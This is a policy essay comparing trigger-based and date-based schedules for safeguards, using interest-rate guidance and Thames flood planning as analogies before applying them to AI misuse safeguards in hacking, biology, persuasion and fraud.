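Businesses and households base decisions partly on what they expect interest rates to be several years ahead. The Federal Reserve had cut its main rate almost to zero in 2008 and wanted people to believe the rate would stay there. In August 2011 it gave a date, saying it expected very low rates until at least mid-2013. It later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. Each time, people could not tell whether officials had become gloomier about the economy or more determined to support it.

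In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced the date with a threshold. It expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that projected inflation was no higher than 2.5%. Unemployment had been 7.7% in November, according to Total Investor's *Fed to Hold Rates Down Until Jobless Rate Is Below 6.5%* (2012). Treasury & Risk (2012) reported that officials considered the threshold consistent with their earlier date, which implies that they expected unemployment to reach 6.5% in about mid-2015. Investors could update their expectations whenever the government published new jobs figures, without waiting for the Federal Reserve to announce another date.

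Unemployment fell faster than officials had expected, to 6.7% by February 2014 and below the 6.5% threshold by April, more than a year early. But the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 77 people in a workforce of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 7.7%. If 13 of them give up looking, 64 people are unemployed in a workforce of 987, and the rate falls just below the threshold without anyone finding a job.

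Employers were hiring, but the share of adults who were working or looking for work had also fallen, by about half a percentage point. Many people with part-time jobs wanted full-time ones, and an unusually large share of the unemployed had been out of work for more than six months. Officials therefore doubted that 6.5% unemployment indicated as strong a job market as they had expected in 2012.

In December 2013 the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep rates near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014 it dropped the 6.5% threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. It did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

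The Federal Reserve did not break a promise by waiting, because its chair, Ben Bernanke, had stressed that 6.5% was a threshold and not a trigger. The threshold ruled out higher rates before that point but did not require them afterwards. An if-then commitment, by contrast, requires action at the threshold. One official, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the March change because he thought the vaguer wording hurt the bank's credibility and created uncertainty.

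The Bank of England had a similar experience. In August 2013 it adopted a threshold of 7% unemployment, which it expected to take about three years to reach. Unemployment soon fell to 7.1%, and the Bank replaced the threshold in February 2014.

In both countries, the threshold was a useful guide while unemployment was well above it, but became least reliable when officials were about to need it. This unreliability did little damage because a central bank doesn't need advance warning to build anything before it acts. It can change its interest rate at its next meeting, usually within two months.

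### When each schedule works

How much the indicator changes during a response is a good guide to whether a trigger can work. The last row uses the worked example's 16-month response and doubling times of 8 and 4 months.

| Case | Who can see the indicator? | Change during the response | What made the indicator misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames defences | Anyone, through tide gauges | About 11 cm in 30 years at the recent rate | It left out wear on the Barrier |
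| Encryption | Perhaps only the machine's owner | Unknown | A better method lowered the danger level |
| Interest rates | Anyone, through monthly official figures | About 0.1 percentage points between meetings | People stopped looking for work |
| AI misuse | Mainly the developer | 2 to 4 doublings in 16 months | Tests saturate or measure the wrong skill |

A trigger works best when everyone can see the indicator and it changes slowly relative to the time needed to respond. The indicator also has to keep tracking the danger as it nears the threshold, although this matters less when the response is quick. The Federal Reserve could tolerate a poor indicator because it could reconsider at every meeting. The Environment Agency doesn't have that flexibility with a barrier that takes decades to build, so it monitors ten indicators and keeps several designs under consideration.

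Dates are better than triggers when the danger may be hidden, when the harm begins before anyone can detect it, or when the response is likely to take longer than the warning allows. They also help when many independent organisations have to act, as with the owners of London's river walls. But planners should set a due date only for something people know how to build. Regular reviews can change the dates in the Thames plan, but there has been little sign of the US encryption timetable being adjusted to new estimates.

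### Where AI differs

AI capability grows far faster than the sea rises. At the recent rate, the Thames rises 3.6 centimetres between ten-year reviews, or about 7% of a 50-centimetre increase in wall height. In the worked example, AI capability crosses a quarter of the three-doubling buffer in the six months between tests if it doubles every 8 months, and half if it doubles every 4 months. The agency could postpone a review by a few years without much harm, but an AI developer that skipped one test at the faster rate could use up the whole buffer before the next test.

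Measures of AI ability are also more open to dispute. Flood planners disagree about how fast the sea will rise, but they can measure its current height with a tide gauge. Few AI tests measure a model's current ability as clearly, which leaves developers more room for judgment. Flood planners have some discretion too. In 2008 they assumed the Barrier could cope with 70 closures a year, but by 2021 they were using a limit of 50.

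The Federal Reserve's experience with unemployment as a trigger is probably the closest guide to how a capability test will behave near its threshold. A developer that has finished its filters can rely on a rough measure, as the Federal Reserve could. A developer that still has to build them is in the same position as the flood planners, but has months to act instead of decades.

Protecting a model's weights is more like encryption, because later security cannot protect weights that have already been stolen, just as it cannot protect messages that have already been recorded. A thief can also copy weights that are not yet dangerous and later make the model more capable with better tools and training. Security may therefore have to be in place well before the model reaches the danger level in any test.

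## How can triggers and dates be combined in each domain?

Planners can give the same safeguard both a trigger and a date, so that one still works if the other fails. They can set a latest start date in case the trigger hasn't fired by then, recalculate dates as growth changes, respond in steps at several alert levels, or split a build so that only its costly part waits for a trigger.

### A trigger with a backstop date

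In the simplest combination, work starts when the trigger fires or on the backstop date, whichever comes first. In the worked example, the danger level is four doublings away and the build takes 12 months. With the original trigger, work starts in month 8, 12 or 20 if capability doubles every 4, 8 or 16 months, respectively.

Suppose planners add a backstop date in month 20. If the tests work, the date doesn't change the schedule, because the trigger will have started the work by then even at the slowest rate. If the tests miss the danger, work still starts in month 20 and ends in month 32, which is on time for a doubling time of 8 months.

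A backstop date in month 20 gives little protection against fast growth. If the tests fail and capability doubles every 4 months, the safeguard is 16 months late. Moving the date to month 12 would cut the delay to 8 months, but when growth is slow, work would start 8 months sooner than under the trigger. To be on time under fast growth, planners would need a backstop date in month 4. The trigger would start work later than that at all three growth rates, so planners might as well drop it.

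People can also move a backstop date, just as EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A backstop date is probably easier to keep if it only sets when to start building a safeguard and the trigger determines when to use it, because fewer outsiders then have a reason to lobby against the date.

### Recalculated dates

Planners can instead keep a calendar and work out the start date again whenever they have a new estimate of growth:

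start date = today + (doublings left × doubling time) − build time − margin

A change in growth takes time to show. After three months, capability is 1.7 times its starting level if it doubles every 4 months and 1.3 times if it doubles every 8. These differ by only 30%, while METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 alone was more than fourfold. After a year the results are 8 times and 2.8 times, which are much easier to tell apart, but in the fast case of the worked example, planners needed to start in month 4.

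Recalculation works better when the danger is further away. If the danger is eight doublings away, the latest safe start in the fast case is month 20, so planners who recognise the faster growth after 12 months still have eight months before they must start.

Planners may also react to changes that aren't real, as when METR's doubling time fell mostly because METR had changed its tasks. One remedy is to bring a date forward after a single worrying estimate but postpone it only after two reassuring ones. This suits safeguards for which acting late would do more harm than wasted effort. However, random errors will then make dates earlier more often than later, so planners should recalculate the schedule from scratch about once a year.

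### Several alert levels

With several alert levels, a developer can attach easy, less disruptive responses to the low ones, where a false alarm does little harm, and keep more burdensome responses for the high ones. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes company policies as escalating thresholds that give each firm a roadmap of the protections it will need. Painter, METR's policy director, has seen such policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realise that this work could one day delay their next model. METR helped to devise the approach and advises companies on it, so Painter's view is not neutral, but it matches Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 filters.

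The levels have to be far enough apart for people to act between them:

gap between levels, in doublings ≥ (detection lag + time to build the next response) / fastest plausible doubling time

If the levels are one doubling apart, capability doubles every 4 months, and detection takes 4 months, then models reach the second level just as managers decide what to do about the first. A large jump in capability can also take a model past two levels in one release. Reaching one level also has to start work on the safeguards for the next, and it is not clear that OpenAI's "High" threshold did this before Astra.

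Each level also needs a test that can still tell models apart. Painter describes how METR spent months trying to create AI research tasks that would take experts eight hours, but models already did about as well as the experts had in their first two hours. Painter suggests that some triggers may have to rely on other evidence, such as incident reports or how much people use a model.

Small developers may be unable to afford the highest security levels. A company with fewer than 30 employees can do frontier AI research, and one person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean stopping all research and moving the whole team of 30 onto security. Cheaper off-the-shelf security would help such firms more than a better-placed threshold.

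In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards attached, but it does not set any.

### A build in two stages

Many safeguards need slow, cheap preparation before the expensive work begins. Staff have to design the system, agree on standards, draft rules and hire specialists. Planners can start this preparation now and begin the expensive work when a trigger is met.

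Suppose the 12-month build in the worked example has a cheap 8-month stage followed by a costly 4-month stage. The cheap stage starts today, and the costly stage starts on a trigger set two doublings below the danger level, with the same 4-month detection lag.

| Actual doubling time | Models reach the trigger | Costly stage starts | Safeguard ready | Models reach the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
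| 4 months | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 16: on time |
| 8 months | Month 16 | Month 20 | Month 24 | Month 32: 8 months early |
| 16 months | Month 32 | Month 36 | Month 40 | Month 64: 24 months early |

The safeguard is never late, because the response to the trigger now takes 8 months instead of 16. Two doublings therefore leave enough time even when each takes only 4 months. Under the staged plan, the developer can also wait until month 12, 20 or 36 to commit to the expensive part, whereas the original trigger committed it to the whole build in month 8, 12 or 20.

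Part of this saving comes from doing the costly work last. If the developer had also done this under the original trigger, that work would have begun in month 16, 20 or 28. Compared with that, the staged plan spends the money 4 months sooner when growth is fast, at the same time when D is 8 months, and 8 months later when growth is slow. This makes sense because the original plan was late only in the fast case.

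The staged plan also works better when there is a jump. In the earlier example, a release in month 8 that lifted models to three doublings above today's level made the original trigger 8 months late. Under the staged plan, the same release sets off the costly stage, which starts in month 12 and ends in month 16, just as models reach the danger level.

Overruns could still make the safeguard late. If both stages take two-thirds longer than planned, as the AI Act's timetable did, the safeguard is ready in month 20 in the fast case, 4 months late. With the original trigger, the same overrun would make it 12 months late.

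Staging helps less when the costly stage is also the slow one. If the cheap stage takes 4 months and the costly one 8, the trigger has to be three doublings below danger, where the original alert level was. The safeguard is still on time in the fast case, but the developer has to commit to the costly stage in month 8, 12 or 20, as before. Software repair follows this pattern, because designing a patch is quick compared with installing it on millions of machines.

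A finished first stage can also become outdated. When growth is slow, it sits unused for 28 months, during which the threat may change and the people who did the work may leave. A developer that has paid for the first stage may also be reluctant to admit that it designed the wrong safeguard.

### When uncertainty is a reason to start sooner

People often treat uncertainty about AI as a reason to wait. Economists have studied when waiting is right for firms deciding whether to build factories or power stations. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) analyses an irreversible project whose costs and benefits both change unpredictably. It rejects the rule that a firm should invest as soon as benefits exceed costs, because a firm that waits can learn more and avoid a mistake.

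That argument weakens when a safeguard takes time to build. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, and there is a 50% chance that the danger will arrive in exactly a year and do $30 million of damage if the safeguard isn't ready. If the developer could build the safeguard instantly, it should wait, because there is only a 50% chance that it will need to spend the $10 million. If the build takes a year, building now costs $10 million, while waiting has an expected cost of $20 million, because there is a 50% chance that the developer will suffer the damage and still have to pay for the safeguard.

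More uncertainty can even favour an earlier start. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that builds power stations to meet irregularly growing demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs the company two and a half times as much as a unit of idle capacity. With a build time of one year, a large increase in uncertainty delays the next power station by about a year on average. With a build time of eight years, the same increase brings the start slightly forward.

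A power company that can build quickly worries mainly about ending up with power stations nobody needs, because it can soon fix a shortage. One that builds slowly also has to worry about shortages that last for years. Greater uncertainty makes both surplus and shortage more likely.

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found a similar effect in 1996, in a model where firms can abandon a project that turns out badly. This option limits their losses, so more uncertainty mainly adds to the possible gain. A firm whose project takes a long time to build can get that gain promptly only if it has already started. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* adds that the delay gives the investor a chance to drop the project before finishing it.

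Maoz (2008) reworked the 1996 model in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* and found that, with a long enough delay, uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and discourages it beyond that. A longer delay widens the range in which uncertainty encourages investment.

Some misuse safeguards fit these assumptions much better than others:

- DNA screening and outbreak detection fit well. They take years to set up, governments can stop partway without losing much, and nobody can buy a substitute at short notice.
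- Strong security for model weights fits fairly well. It takes a long time to build, but a company that stops halfway may have wasted a lot of money on buildings and equipment.
- A finished filter does not fit. A developer can switch it on or off almost at once, so it only has to compare today's risk with today's inconvenience to users.
- A safeguard that nobody knows how to build does not fit either, because planners cannot say how long the delay is. They can still start research, which is a cheap first stage.

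The theory supports only a modest conclusion, because the electricity company can see current demand while a developer is unsure how capable its own model is, and because the early-start effect in the 2000 model is small. A stronger result is that long build times make the decision much less sensitive to uncertainty. If the company gives future costs the same weight as present ones, uncertainty makes no difference to its plan once the build takes longer than about 10 months. The cut-off is about 20 months if shortage and idle capacity are equally costly, and it falls as shortage becomes more costly. Uncertainty about growth is therefore a poor reason to delay a slow safeguard against serious harm.

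### Combinations in use and proposed

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, pairs triggers with forecasts. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It becomes a calendar for safeguards only if the company subtracts the time each safeguard takes to build from the early end of that range. Revising the estimate also changes the safeguard dates.

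Anthropic's current policy combines thresholds with dated goals. For example, its main table pairs a threshold, AI that could automate the work of large research teams, with work that the company's roadmap mostly schedules by date, including central records of AI development and an automated search for jailbreaks. Anthropic is therefore building safeguards before the threshold is reached, much as in a staged plan. But if models cross the threshold before the work is finished, the policy generally requires the company to report and justify the remaining risk, not to stop. Anthropic must also discuss missed goals in its regular risk reports, which makes it harder to miss a date without anyone noticing.

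Governments have a similar choice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. Like the cheap first stage of a build, this lets the state gather evidence and expertise before it decides on costlier rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Disclosure doesn't make the next law faster to pass, so lawmakers should draft it while the evidence comes in.

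Sarma and colleagues argue that each policy needs its own kind of trigger. Security measures should take effect when a model first shows a dangerous capability, before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible job losses, but governments have to prepare in advance because they need years to pass the laws and set up the systems that deliver it. This is also a staged build, in which governments prepare on a set schedule and begin payments when job losses trigger them.

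They are wary of automatic tripwires, though, because AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests that people expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would use such milestones to prompt a reassessment, for example when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks. This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had decided beforehand how to respond to those milestones. Companies did respond when they had decided beforehand, as with Claude Opus 4 and Astra.

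The industry-wide limits that OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 would work as a series of triggers. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a pick among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Developers can calculate perplexity repeatedly during training with little compute, which would shorten the detection lag. But it would make a poor trigger for misuse safeguards, because a developer can train a model to be better at hacking or persuasion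 without much improving its prediction of ordinary text.

The proposal also does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, thinks it amounts to saying there are no limits. His criticism is too dismissive of the principle, which would put the burden of proof on developers, but it is a fair complaint about a plan with no first limit. OpenAI could answer it by publishing a numerical first limit and a backstop date for agreeing on the rest.

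OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This trigger needs no capability test, and there is no dispute over whether it has been met, because everyone can tell when a training run is about to continue. But if every run needs the same documents, staff may come to treat them as routine paperwork.

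### Choosing a schedule for each domain

The right schedule for a safeguard depends largely on how fast and clear the tests are, how large the forecast error is, and how long the safeguard takes to build.

| Domain | Tests | Forecast error | Build time | Suggested schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Fast and clear until they saturate | Moderate for about a year ahead, large after that | Weeks to strengthen existing filters, years to replace neglected systems | Several alert levels for releases; quarterly recalculated dates for repairs; slow work starts now |
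| Biology | Quick tests have saturated, and laboratory trials take most of a year | At least five years in the best-documented case | Filters exist; DNA screening takes years | Fixed dates for DNA screening; filters stay on until evidence justifies relaxing them |
| Persuasion | Precise, but with no agreed danger level | Nobody has a usable forecast | Weeks to prepare a response team, years to pass a labelling law | Dates set before each election |
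| Fraud | Reported losses, which don't show AI's share | Large, because much besides AI affects losses | Months or years to change payment systems | Basic checks by a fixed date; stronger checks when total losses rise |

**Hacking.** Developers can test every new model against simulated networks before release, so triggers should control who gets access. A model that can break into a weakly defended network might need stronger filters and account checks. One that can break into a well-defended network might also need its hacking functions restricted to approved defenders, as with Astra. Developers should build both responses in advance so they only have to switch them on when a model meets a trigger.

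Work outside the AI companies needs to be scheduled by date. Suppose replacing old, insecure systems takes three years and models' hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. To give three years' warning, an alert level would have to be nearly eight doublings below the danger level, where models are about 200 times less capable. No test could show that such weak models were on the way to becoming dangerous, so the replacement has to be scheduled by date, starting now. For repairs that take less than a year, planners can recalculate dates every quarter.

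The strongest objection to using triggers here is that test results can jump from total failure to total success in one step, as they did on AISI's hardest network. Having several alert levels doesn't help if one model passes them all at once. This is a serious problem for safeguards that developers haven't built yet, but much less so for finished ones, because a developer that tests before release can hold the model back until those safeguards are on. Testers can get more warning for safeguards that aren't built yet by scoring how far a model gets into a network, instead of recording only whether it breaks in.

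**Biology.** DNA screening should run on fixed dates with no capability trigger. The replacement for the April 2024 US framework will be fully in force about 42 months after the original. If capability doubled every 4 months, a trigger for a safeguard that slow would have to fire more than ten doublings before the safeguard was needed, and the quick tests can no longer provide that much warning. Congress could also write a simple minimum into law, such as checking every order against an existing list of dangerous sequences, to take effect on a backstop date if officials had not finished the detailed rules.

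Leading developers already run filters against biological misuse, so in this domain a trigger is most useful for deciding when to relax a safeguard. Laboratory trials are too slow to give warning, but a developer can wait eight months for one before loosening a filter. In the meantime, the developer can reduce the harm to legitimate research, as Anthropic does by exempting trusted users from some of its filters.

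Critics can fairly object that nobody has shown the danger to be real, and that dates set now could burden scientists for years over a threat that may not exist. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete all the core tasks than those without it. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and the models it tested are more than a year old. The objection is also much weaker against DNA screening than against filters, because screening also stops people who never used AI and mainly burdens suppliers, while a filter can block a virologist's ordinary work. If the evidence of danger stays weak, developers should loosen the filters, but governments should keep the screening.

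**Persuasion.** A capability trigger would be premature because there is no agreement on how much persuasion is dangerous. The same skill can also do good. Fortune (2025) mentions research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Election dates, however, are known in advance, so platforms and election officials can have staff ready from a few months before each vote to trace fake recordings and publish corrections. If they stand most of those staff down afterwards, a false alarm like the one in 2024 wastes less effort.

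The main weakness is that propaganda continues between elections. AI could shift opinions slowly through millions of private conversations, and a response team that looks for fake recordings would miss this. Developers should therefore keep running persuasion experiments on new models, even without an alert threshold. Regular results would show whether the effect was growing and give researchers the data they need to choose a threshold. In April 2025, however, OpenAI made testing for disinformation risks voluntary, according to Fortune.

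**Fraud.** Banks and phone companies can act before they know how good AI is at fraud. They can introduce basic protections by a fixed date, such as a delay on large first-time transfers, and add stricter ones if reported losses rise faster than an agreed rate. The trigger should use total fraud losses, because the protections work whether or not a scammer used AI.

A trigger based on losses fires only after people have lost money. That would be unacceptable for a rare catastrophe, but fraud consists of many separate crimes, so early cases can lead to protection for later victims, and banks can refund some of the money. The delay still matters, because annual figures might not show a sharp rise for a year or more. Banks see suspicious payments every day, and monthly reporting would cut most of the delay.
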